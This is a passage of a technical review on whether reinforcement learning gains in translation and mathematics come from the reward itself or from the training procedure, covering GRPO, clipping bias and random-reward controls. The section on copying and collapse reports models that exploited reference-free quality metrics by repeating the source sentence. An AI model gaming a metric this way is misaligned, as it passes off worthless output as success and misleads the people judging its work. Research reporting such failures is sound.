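where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. With equal rewards, a token at 0.001 therefore rises a hundred times more slowly than one at 0.1. Drawing more samples makes each update less noisy but leaves this average as it is.

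Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give an example with three actions, which have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is 0.149, so by the formula the second-best action's score at first rises more than four times as fast as the best action's. Even with exact gradients, the policy drifts towards the second-best action and needs over 7,000 updates to get away from it. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the policy stays near an inferior action for about 8 million updates, although in theory it eventually reaches the best one. Mei and Osband's remedy gives rare bad actions almost no weight in the update and keeps most of the weight of rare good ones. They tested it on small choice problems and handwritten digits, but not on text.

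### Targets in second, third and fourth place

Choshen and colleagues tested their argument on a single softmax layer with 30,715 token scores from a pretrained Transformer. They assigned a reward of 2 to one target token, 1 to the ten tokens that were initially most likely, and 0 to all others. This imitates a model whose leading candidates are decent but not the best. They used a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times the usual rate in translation, because no lower rate improved the expected reward.

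On average over 100 starting distributions, the target became the most probable token within 100,000 updates only if it started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the model gave nearly all its probability to a single token, whether or not that was the target.

The unrewarded tokens help to explain how a target with twice the reward can lose. Here is an invented distribution of the same kind:

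| | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Average change in score (times learning rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.60 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.060 |
| Target | 0.05 | 2 | +1.10 | +0.055 |
| Other leading tokens | 0.20 | 1 | +0.10 | – |
| Rest of the vocabulary | 0.15 | 0 | −0.90 | – |

The unrewarded tokens lower the average reward to 0.90, so the mode's reward is above average. Its score therefore rises, slightly faster than the target's, and keeps rising until the unrewarded tokens together have less probability than the target.

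Rank is only a rough guide to how fast a token can rise, because the update depends on the token's probability. Suppose there were only two tokens, the target with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of 1, and every update equalled the average. At a learning rate of 0.1, a target starting at 5% would become as probable as the other token after about 120 updates. Starting from 1%, it would need about 540, from 0.1% about 5,100, and from 0.01% about 50,000. A third-place token could have any of these starting probabilities, depending on how peaked the distribution is. The simulated runs were slower than this estimate unless their targets started very improbable, so random draws and unrewarded tokens may also have slowed them.

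Choshen and colleagues estimated that a full run makes about a million updates on tokens the model gets wrong, since it covers about 30 epochs of 100,000 tokens and the model already gets about two thirds of them right. The simulation makes errors easier to correct than they would be in a real run by applying all of its updates to one context, but harder to correct by leaving out shared parameters.

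Minimum risk training had a similar limit. Over 50,000 updates with a sample size of 20, it moved the target from second place to first but struggled when the target started in third place or below. Unlike REINFORCE, it can give a rare token nearly the same weight as the others in the sample, but only if the token is sampled. The smoothing setting that evens out the weights also multiplies the gradient. At the simulation's value of 0.005, updates are roughly 200 times smaller than at 1, which may explain some of the slowness.

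### Where the gold tokens moved

In the real translation model, about half of the gold tokens that weren't already ranked first were ranked fourth or lower. This was the case in about a sixth of all contexts, and according to the simulations, reinforcement learning should give these tokens almost no improvement. After training with the BLEU reward, more gold tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change across the rest of the top ten. Some gold tokens may have risen from below rank 1,000 to between 10 and 1,000, but tokens at those ranks are too improbable to affect the output.

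The simulations predicted this pattern, but the constant reward produced a similar one, so the change in ranks is no better evidence than the BLEU scores that the reward caused the gains. The count of errors is also too high, because Choshen and colleagues assumed that each position has only one right token. If the reference has "reconvene" and the model ranks "meet" first, they count an error even where either word would be correct.

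Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the rank analysis in 2021 on familiar text. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 moved more gold tokens out of the lowest rank, and a reward baseline also helped. They concluded that low-ranked tokens can rise after all. Both results are consistent with how sampling works. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, a temperature of 1.2 nearly triples the last token's chance of being sampled, to 0.0027. A baseline can help even a token that is never sampled, because lowering the probability of a poor sample leaves more for the other tokens, as Chung and colleagues note.

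A token can leave the lowest rank and still be far from the top, though. The run at temperature 1.2 gained only 0.03 BLEU with a beam of five. It raised the gold token's average probability by 0.060, compared with 0.076 for ordinary sampling, 0.083 for the average baseline and 0.003 for the constant reward. More varied sampling may help the tokens at the bottom at the expense of those already close to the top. The rank analysis also leaves out unfamiliar text, where training replaced many modes, although most of the new ones may already have been almost as probable as those they replaced.

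Recent work on language models has found much the same pattern, with one exception. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training hardly changed most token distributions, and where it did change them, it mainly moved probability among existing candidates. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined the 10% of positions with the largest changes. At those positions, between 89.3% and 99.4% of the tuned models' first choices were already in the original model's top three.

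The exception came when they trained two models to follow instructions about the form of an answer, then gave the models mathematics problems. The token that most often ranked first at the start of the answer after training had a median rank before training of 14.5 in one model and 18 in the other, with average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. Training repeats much the same choice at the start of every answer, and a token with a probability of 0.4% has a 98% chance of being drawn at least once in 1,000 draws. A low-ranked token can therefore rise if the same choice recurs often enough, but most positions in a translation don't recur like that.

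### A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens

In 2022 Yehudai and colleagues asked whether vocabulary size was the obstacle. In reinforcement learning the model has to find the gold token by trial, which should take longer when there are more tokens to try.

They pretrained models to translate German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English, on fairly small collections of 208,000 to 284,000 sentence pairs. For each language, one model had a target vocabulary of the usual size, 17,000 to 31,000 tokens, and another had only 1,000, so English words were split into shorter pieces. They then trained both models further with minimum risk training, using a BLEU reward and eight candidate translations per sentence.

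| Source language | Usual vocabulary: before | After | Gain | 1,000 tokens: before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.07 | 25.67 | +0.60 | 21.83 | 23.23 | +1.40 |
| Czech | 15.16 | 15.33 | +0.17 | 13.79 | 14.62 | +0.83 |
| Russian | 16.67 | 16.90 | +0.23 | 14.63 | 15.73 | +1.10 |
| Turkish | 12.76 | 12.98 | +0.22 | 10.37 | 11.96 | +1.59 |

The average gain was 1.23 points with the small vocabulary and 0.31 with the usual one. In preliminary tests, changing the random seed moved scores by only 0.01, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. But the small-vocabulary models started 1.4 to 3.2 points lower, and even after reinforcement learning they scored below the models with the usual vocabulary that hadn't been through it. Weaker models often gain more from this kind of training, as the studies of 2015 to 2018 had found. The experiment therefore can't separate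 the effects of fewer tokens and a weaker start.

Splitting words into pieces does not by itself make a rare word easier to sample. Suppose "reconvene" has a probability of 0.001 as a single token. If a small-vocabulary model builds it from three pieces with a probability of 0.1 each, the chance of sampling the whole word is still 0.001. But the pieces also occur in many other words, so the model has more training examples from which to learn when to use them.

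Yehudai and colleagues also compared the ranks of gold tokens over 700,000 positions. The share of gold tokens ranked first rose more than twice as much with the small vocabulary as with the usual one. Of the first hundred ranks, 83 had a smaller share of gold tokens after training with the small vocabulary, compared with only 2 with the usual one. They took this as a sign that training with the small vocabulary was promoting tokens from further down the ranking. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the first hundred ranks are a tenth of the small vocabulary and less than 1% of the usual one.

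### An output layer that groups similar words

Since a small vocabulary lowers overall quality, Yehudai and colleagues looked for a way to get its benefit without changing the vocabulary. The last layer of the model holds a vector $\rho_i$, a list of numbers, for each token. The token's score is the product of this vector and the decoder's internal state $v$:

$$z_i = \rho_i \cdot v$$

If "meet" and "meets" have similar vectors, a change in $v$ that raises one score also raises the other, so rewarding one promotes both. After ordinary pretraining, related words had hardly more similar vectors than random pairs of words. Yehudai and colleagues replaced these vectors with ones from BERT, a language model that Google had trained on far more text. BERT's vectors clearly separated forms of the same word from random pairs, but did much less well with synonyms.

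The first test of the idea was an artificial task with ten actions, each copied 400 times, so the policy had 4,000 to choose from. Networks that started with identical vectors for all copies of an action learned faster than networks that started with random vectors. Keeping the identical vectors fixed during training helped further, but keeping random vectors fixed prevented learning. Real words are never exact copies of one another, so the benefit in translation should be smaller.

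In the translation experiments all models used BERT's vocabulary of 30,526 tokens.

| Training | German | Czech | Russian | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised pretraining | 22.38 | 15.81 | 17.31 | 12.60 | 17.03 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 23.19 | 15.81 | 17.31 | 12.66 | 17.24 |
| Then reinforcement learning, frozen output layer | 23.14 | 16.04 | 17.78 | 13.18 | 17.54 |
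| Supervised pretraining with BERT's vectors | 23.46 | 16.59 | 18.14 | 14.15 | 18.09 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 24.44 | 17.04 | 18.68 | 14.37 | 18.63 |
| Then reinforcement learning, frozen output layer | 24.71 | 17.37 | 18.30 | 14.55 | 18.73 |

The full method, with BERT's vectors and a frozen output layer, beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.5 points on average. Pretraining with BERT's vectors added 1.06 of those points before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then added 0.65 points, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary method, so only 0.43 of the 1.5 points came from making reinforcement learning more effective.

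The supervised gain depended on keeping BERT's vectors frozen during pretraining too. When they could change, the average gain was only about 0.1. Freezing them also cuts the number of trainable parameters by more than 60%, which may itself help with so little data.

Two professional annotators rated 100 translations per language from 0 to 100 for how well they conveyed the meaning of the reference. The full method scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning in all four languages, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.000085). Google's raters saw no benefit in 2016, but they compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. Yehudai and colleagues compared two tuned models, one with much better pretraining, so their ratings support the whole method but don't isolate what reinforcement learning contributed.

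### Whether the reward produced the 2022 gains

Yehudai and colleagues report no run with constant or random rewards, which would have helped separate the effect of the reward from that of the ordinary supervised loss, which made up 30% of their training objective. A supervised update raises the gold token's score whatever its rank, without having to sample it first, and the increase is near its maximum when the token's probability is 0.001. Minimum risk training, in contrast, used eight candidates from beam search, which returns only highly probable translations. If gold tokens rose from far down the ranking, the supervised loss is the more likely cause. The rank figures therefore don't refute the 2019 claim, which was about learning from a model's own samples.

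Peakiness could also have contributed. Lower normalized entropy indicates a more peaked distribution. During reinforcement learning, it fell from 0.300 to 0.269 in the small-vocabulary model and rose from 0.258 to 0.264 in the usual model. The model that became more peaked also had the larger BLEU gain, but two models are too few to show that one caused the other.

A constant reward produces no update in minimum risk training, so the missing control would amount to training on the supervised loss alone. Yehudai and colleagues ran a similar control for German. Giving the supervised loss a weight of 0.3 worked better than giving it a weight of 0 or a weight of 1, which leaves out the reward. They don't report the scores, but unless the difference was noise, the BLEU reward must have helped on this language pair.

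They add that the small vocabulary still gained more when they trained on the reward alone, and they label that run with a weight of 1. In their formula, however, a weight of 1 means the supervised loss alone. If the label is a mistake, the result supports their explanation. If they did run the formula with a weight of 1, the small vocabulary gained more from extra supervised training, without any reward.

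## Translation with learned rewards and group-based training, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have changed both the reward and the algorithm since the experiments of 2019 and 2021. Many now reward a translation for its score on a learned quality metric, alone or together with BLEU. One such metric, COMET, is a neural network trained on human ratings. It uses the source sentence, the translation and a reference to predict how people would rate the translation. COMET-Kiwi, introduced in 2022, makes the same kind of prediction without a reference, so it can also score translations of text that nobody has translated.

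The algorithm is usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024 and was first used to train language models on mathematics. Some of the gains are far larger than the 0.4 BLEU gain of 2019. But a constant reward is useless as a control under GRPO, and translation researchers don't seem to have replaced it with another.

### One GRPO update on four translations

GRPO samples a group of $K$ translations of the same source sentence and scores each of them. It then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

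$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Translations with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative one become less probable.

Suppose the model samples four translations and a metric gives them rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Their average is 0.35 and their standard deviation is 0.15. The table shows the advantages for these rewards, for a reward of 1 on every translation, and for rewards decided by coin flips.

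| Translation | Metric reward | Advantage | Constant reward | Advantage | Coin-flip reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| D | 0.6 | +1.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The training program then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

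Here $\rho_i$ is the translation's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For the first update after sampling, $\rho_i$ is 1, and the first term has the same gradient as REINFORCE with the group average as the baseline. In any further updates on the same samples, the clipping removes the incentive to raise translation D's probability once it has risen by 20% (for the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2). The last term is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the pretrained one.

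With a constant reward, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Programs usually add a tiny number to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that only the penalty then remains. But the model starts training identical to the pretrained one, so the penalty has no effect either, and training would leave the model unchanged.

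Repeating the 2019 control with GRPO would therefore show no gain from the constant reward, whatever the model or task. This result would follow from the formula alone, so it would not show that the real reward mattered.

A random reward avoids this problem. If a coin flip sets the reward for each of four translations, the rewards differ in seven groups out of eight, and the advantages in those groups are not zero. Whenever the rewards in a group differ, the squared advantages average 1, so random rewards produce updates about as large as informative ones do. These updates cancel on average but still change the model, as the updates from a constant reward did under REINFORCE. Training with random rewards can therefore measure what the rest of the procedure contributes. Some language models have improved at mathematics when trained this way.

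In 2019, positive rewards pushed up the probability of every sampled translation. GRPO removes this effect by subtracting the group's average reward. Even if the effect produced the 2019 gain, it can't explain the newer gains.

### NLLB-200 in thirteen languages

Most GRPO studies of translation use large general-purpose language models. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) applied GRPO to NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. NLLB-200 has separate encoder and decoder networks, like the models in the earlier dispute.

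They trained versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters to translate from English into 13 languages. Training made three passes over about 1,000 English sentences, without reference translations. For each sentence, the model sampled 12 translations at a temperature of 1.2. The reward was the average of the COMET-Kiwi score and a similarity score from LaBSE, a network that represents sentences in different languages as comparable vectors. They measured the results with chrF++, which counts overlapping character sequences as well as words, so a word with the wrong ending gets partial credit.

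Scores rose for all 13 languages with both models. The larger model gained an average of 1.4 points, ranging from 0.12 for Yoruba to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese. Bilingual annotators then compared 50 pairs of translations for each of four languages, without knowing which version of the smaller model had produced each translation.

| Language | Gain in chrF++ | Preferred the tuned model | Preferred the pretrained model | No preference |
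|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| Turkish | +0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Polish | +0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

Only the preference for Traditional Chinese was statistically significant. Each language had a single annotator, so the test could easily have missed a small improvement in the other three languages.

The reward never used the reference translations from which chrF++ is calculated, so the model did not simply learn to exploit the test metric. But the paper reports no run with random, constant or shuffled rewards, so its results don't settle whether the reward caused the gain.

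As a control for decoding, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues sampled from the pretrained model at a temperature of 1.2. Its score for Basque fell from 47.64 to 30.03, so flattening the distribution doesn't explain the gains. But the 2019 suspicion was about sharpening the distribution, and testing that would require temperatures below 1.

Choosing the best checkpoint could account for the smallest gains, such as 0.1 for Yoruba or Belarusian, but not a gain of 5 points. The program tested the model on 100 sentences every 50 steps, so a run of 3,000 steps gives about 60 checkpoints to choose from.

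NLLB-200 mixes traditional and simplified scripts in its output, so training may have improved the Traditional Chinese score largely by making the model use one script consistently. An uninformative reward might also do this, though in repeated runs the model should sometimes end up using the wrong script. The paper also gives two sets of figures for the smaller model. Traditional Chinese rises by 3.94 points from 13.90 in one set and by 5.07 from 16.60 in the other.

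For the second set, three passes of supervised fine-tuning on reference translations of the same sentences raised chrF++ by an average of 2.1 points, and GRPO raised it by 1.7 without any references. GRPO's gain was about 80% of the supervised one, close to the three quarters that minimum risk training achieved on unfamiliar text in 2021. Gains this close to supervised ones are hard to attribute to sharpening alone, but only training with an uninformative reward would test this directly.

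Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also conclude that gains tended to be largest where the pretrained model was weakest and the reward was best at distinguishing good translations from bad. A link between gains and the reward's accuracy would be indirect evidence that the reward mattered, because random changes to the model wouldn't produce one. They measured accuracy on six versions of each sentence, from the reference down to nonsense. But in their figures for the larger model, the rank correlation between accuracy and gain is about −0.16. The accuracies were all high, so they could predict little about the gains.

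The evidence also doesn't support the claim about weak models. The paper reports a correlation of +0.67 between starting score and gain across the languages other than Traditional Chinese, so those with higher starting scores tended to gain more.

### Different rewards, same procedure

Newer studies also compare rewards within one training procedure, as two groups did in 2015. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with GRPO on about 13,000 English–Chinese examples, using BLEU, COMET-Kiwi or their sum as the reward. The table gives English-to-Chinese scores for their 3-billion-parameter model. XCOMET is another learned metric, which no run used as a reward.

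| Reward | BLEU | COMET-Kiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| Both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |

Training with either metric alone as the reward raised that metric about twice as much as training with the other did. XCOMET scores fell by 1.5 points after training with BLEU and rose by 9.8 after training with COMET-Kiwi. These differences are far larger than the variation between runs in earlier translation studies, and a procedure that ignored the reward could not produce them.

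However, both rewards also raised BLEU and COMET-Kiwi by at least 8.4 points, and the source of this shared gain is less clear. Both metrics penalize gross errors, so training on either should remove some of them. But the pretrained model also had to learn to write its reasoning and its translation between different markers, and any output in the wrong format got a reward of −3, regardless of translation quality. Some of the shared gain may come from learning this format. A run that kept the format reward but made the quality score random would separate the two effects.

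In the 7-billion-parameter model, which started out stronger, the shared gain mostly disappeared. In Chinese-to-English translation, training on BLEU raised BLEU from 18.23 to 23.56 but lowered COMET-Kiwi from 68.27 to 65.35 and XCOMET from 84.99 to 82.12. If the procedure improved translation in general, the improvement was too small to offset the damage measured by COMET-Kiwi and XCOMET.

Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to an uninformative reward, though they didn't intend it as one. They translated software manuals whose text contains XML, the tags that mark headings, links and buttons. A language model first went through supervised fine-tuning on such documents, and then through GRPO with one of several rewards:

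- **Content-BLEU** is the BLEU score after removing the tags.
- **TreeSim** measures how similar the arrangement of tags is to that in the reference.
- **XML-Match** is 1 if the arrangement is identical and 0 otherwise.
- **Node-chrF** compares the text inside each pair of corresponding tags.
- **XML-Validity** is 1 if a program can read the output as XML, and 0 if it can't.

The table averages their results over four translation directions and two versions of the documents, one with full markup and one with only the tags inside sentences.

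| Reward | Change in Content-BLEU | Change in XML-Match (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Content-BLEU | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| TreeSim | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| XML-Match | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Node-chrF | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| XML-Validity | −0.8 | +0.5 |

XML-Validity was close to a constant reward, because about 95% of the fine-tuned model's outputs were already valid. GRPO sampled eight translations per document. If each has an independent 95% chance of being valid, all eight are valid about two thirds of the time, and the update is then zero. If one is invalid, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, regardless of how well they translate the text. Content-BLEU fell on average under this reward, so sampling, updating and choosing a checkpoint didn't by themselves improve the translations.

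That is the best evidence in these studies against a gain from the procedure alone. But a reward that usually gives no update changes the model less than the others do, so the run doesn't test the effect of full-sized random updates. The averages also depend heavily on one direction, Chinese to English with the simpler markup, where the fine-tuned model scored 32.24 and the tuned versions scored from 28.39 to 37.76. With 190 test documents per language pair, some of that spread may be chance.

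Training with TreeSim as the reward raised Content-BLEU, even though TreeSim ignores wording. TreeSim may still contain some information about translation quality, because a model that skips a paragraph usually loses the paragraph's tags too. The training procedure itself could also have caused a small gain, but then training with XML-Validity as the reward should have produced some of it.

Song and colleagues conclude that the best way to improve a metric is to use it as the reward. Their averages support this for Content-BLEU but not for XML-Match, which rose more when TreeSim was the reward than when XML-Match was. A likely reason is that TreeSim gives partial credit, so the eight translations in a group more often have different rewards.

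### When the samples are all alike

GRPO also needs variety within a group, because it learns from differences in reward between the sampled translations. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, found that Meta's translation models for 1,600 languages had low-entropy output distributions after supervised fine-tuning, and the gradients almost vanished. If a model gives one translation a probability of 0.9, about 43% of groups of eight will contain only that translation, so every sample in those groups will earn the same reward.

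They switched to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that avoids groups without a usable difference in reward, and raised the group size to 64. In the same example, the chance of 64 identical translations is about one in a thousand. Training needs varied translations, which may also be why Edunov and colleagues' flatter model gained more in 2017.

Peakiness, the suspected source of the 2019 gain, is therefore an obstacle under GRPO, where a sharply peaked model learns more slowly or stops.

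Alastruey and colleagues first tried BLEU and chrF++ as rewards and ended with an equal mixture of chrF++ and MetricX, another learned metric. They found that the choice of training data mattered a great deal. When the prompts all followed a few narrow templates, the model improved on similar prompts but generalized poorly. The final changes relative to supervised fine-tuning were small, between −0.001 and +0.012 on XCOMET's scale from 0 to 1. The reward, the data and the algorithm all changed, so these results can't show how much each contributed.

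*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) used GRPO to train a language model to translate a language it hardly knew. The three runs used the same chrF reward but different prompts. With a dictionary, example sentences and grammar notes in the prompt, the training reward reached 0.68. With the dictionary removed, it reached 0.62. With none of this material, it levelled off near 0.29 after about 50 steps, close to where the untuned model had started.

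An informative reward was evidently not enough, because the model also had to be able to sample a good translation. The reference material made the right words probable enough to be sampled, which agrees with Choshen and colleagues' argument about rare tokens. This is also another case in which the training procedure brought little improvement by itself, although the run without reference material isn't a control for the procedure because it still had an informative reward.

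Apparently no translation study from 2025 or 2026 trained with random or constant rewards, though such a run could easily be missed in an appendix. The existing comparisons show that the reward changes the result, but not how much of a typical gain would remain if the reward contained no information. That amount may differ between a language model that is still learning an output format and a translation model that can already translate.

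### Copying, repetition and collapse

Training that goes wrong gives some of the clearest evidence that a reward steers a model. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for their scores on metrics that use no reference translation. In some language directions, the models began to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it, and the metrics could give such a copy a perfect score. The metrics also penalized output in the wrong language too lightly. When the task was to translate into Chinese, MetricX gave a Korean translation −2.36 on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

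Random updates can also ruin a model, but there is no particular reason to expect them to lead it to the outputs that a metric overrates. Liu and colleagues responded by changing the reward to give every output in the wrong language the minimum score of −25 and to include a measure of whether each source word has a counterpart in the translation. They also cite earlier work in which researchers had to add hand-written rules to stop a model from exploiting a quality metric.

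The repetition reported in the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on Tencent's translation models, is harder to interpret. Late in reinforcement learning, the models tended to produce repetitive text, and the team added a penalty for it because they feared that training would collapse. The reward combined three measures: the XCOMET score, a score from another language model, and the share of important terms that the output had in common with the reference. If these scores do not fall when text is repeated, or if repeating a sentence gives the model more chances to include the right terms, the reward itself could have encouraged the repetition.

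But repetition could also have come from sharpening. Once a phrase has appeared in a text, a language model often gives it a higher probability, and a more peaked distribution makes it harder for the model to stop repeating it. Too high a learning rate could also cause repetition. The reward curve would help distinguish these causes. If the reward rose as the repetition spread, the model was probably exploiting the reward, while a falling reward would suggest instability. Tencent's team describes the problem without saying whether the reward rose or fell.

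In the NLLB-200 study, the reward may have lost its influence in training on Tibetan. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the smaller model's best checkpoint gained 2.47 chrF++ points. Without early stopping, the two models' scores fell from 23.37 and 26.45 to below 2.0. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute the drop to dividing by the standard deviation. Late in training, all 12 translations of a sentence had nearly equal rewards, and the division turned tiny differences into large updates.

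If the rewards in the four-translation example are instead 0.502, 0.503, 0.503 and 0.506, the differences between them are a hundred times smaller. The study adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −0.94, −0.31, −0.31 and +1.56, almost the same as in the original example. Differences that may be meaningless therefore affect the model's training about as much as the original ones did.

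Other causes are possible. COMET-Kiwi's scores for Tibetan had a correlation with quality of only 0.12 in magnitude, compared with 0.81 or more for the other languages, so half of the reward may have favoured bad output from the start. The published formula also divides a translation's probability by its probability under the pretrained model rather than under the model that sampled it. If the program follows that formula, a below-average translation that has become 50 times more probable since pretraining is penalised 50 times as strongly, and the clipping doesn't limit the penalty.

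If the explanation based on tiny reward differences is right, the last part of the Tibetan run was close to training on random rewards, and that training destroyed the model's ability to translate.

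## The same question in language models: random rewards in mathematics

Training on random rewards has sometimes made a language model much better at mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, with a coin flip as the reward for each answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. So about three quarters of that gain apparently required no information about which answers were right.

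### Five rewards and ten models

Researchers usually train models on mathematics by giving an answer a reward of 1 if its final result matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues kept the algorithm, GRPO, but changed the rule for which answers received a 1. The table shows the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4%.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
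|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the known solution | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | +13.8 |

The probability of a reward hardly affected the eventual gain. Rewarding 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% of answers at random eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, with groups of 16 answers, about 98% of groups would contain no reward and produce no update. Rewarding no answers changed nothing, as expected from the GRPO formula, which gives no update when all rewards are equal.

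They then repeated the experiment on nine other models. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Meta's Llama 3 models mostly stayed flat or got worse on uninformative rewards. The large gain from random rewards was therefore mostly limited to Qwen2.5-Math, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of that model improved more slowly than the larger one.

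### Code that never runs

To explain the difference between models, Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that training could have strengthened. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and made up the output because it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the gain.

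Writing code hurt other models. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those answers were right, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. An update that amplifies whatever a model already does most would therefore help Qwen2.5-Math-7B and harm Qwen2.5-7B. Rewards for correct answers made Qwen2.5-7B write less code, and 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it switched to plain language.

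Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4% and the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 36.2% to 60.4%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python", the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect-answer reward still raised its MATH-500 score by as much as before. They suggest that training also improved the model in other ways, such as making it repeat itself less. With rewards for correct answers, the share of answers containing code rose, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in plain language. With random rewards, the share rose but did not later fall.

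### A low starting score

The untrained model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the Spurious Rewards team, describes an accidental improvement from using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt. With this prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 68.8%, which is 19.4 points higher than with its default prompt and two points below the model trained on random rewards.

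Chandak, Goel and Prabhu see this as a general problem. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, a properly evaluated untrained model beat the trained one. Better answer parsing, the recommended temperature or a longer output limit could have produced the same improvement without training. They acknowledge that some comparisons are uneven, because Qwen's official scores come from prompts with worked examples.

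An unfairly low starting score inflates the gain from every reward by the same amount. It could explain much of the gain that correct and random rewards shared, but not why correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points.

### Clipping as a ratchet

Bad prompting explains why there was so much to gain, but not how random rewards improved the model. The fact that most of the rewarded answers were correct doesn't explain it either. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, and because the rewards are random, most of the penalized answers are correct too.

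Shao and colleagues suspected the clipping rule. When GRPO makes several updates from one batch of samples, clipping cancels upward pushes on a token above 1.2 times its probability at sampling and downward pushes below 0.8 times. These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently:

| Probability at sampling | Upward pushes stop above | Downward pushes stop below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.08 (out of reach) | 0.72 |
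| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Random rewards push the likely token's probability up and down equally often. If chance takes it below 0.72, only the upward pushes still take effect, so it tends to recover. Its upper limit is above 1, which no probability can exceed, so that limit never stops it from rising. The unlikely token can reach a limit in both directions. Over many batches, this difference gradually strengthens what the model already prefers, which in Qwen2.5-Math-7B would include starting to write Python.

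To test the idea, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One was to switch it off in the code, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch of samples produced only one update and no token could reach a limit. Random rewards gained about 21 points with clipping, but the gains were no longer reliable without it, although some runs still improved by chance. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their February 2026 revision they presented clipping bias as the explanation.

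Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias by comparing algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under two methods without clipping, including RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other samples as the baseline. Accuracy changed a lot under GRPO and under PPO, an older algorithm that also clips. But GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. They then tested the algorithms on a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

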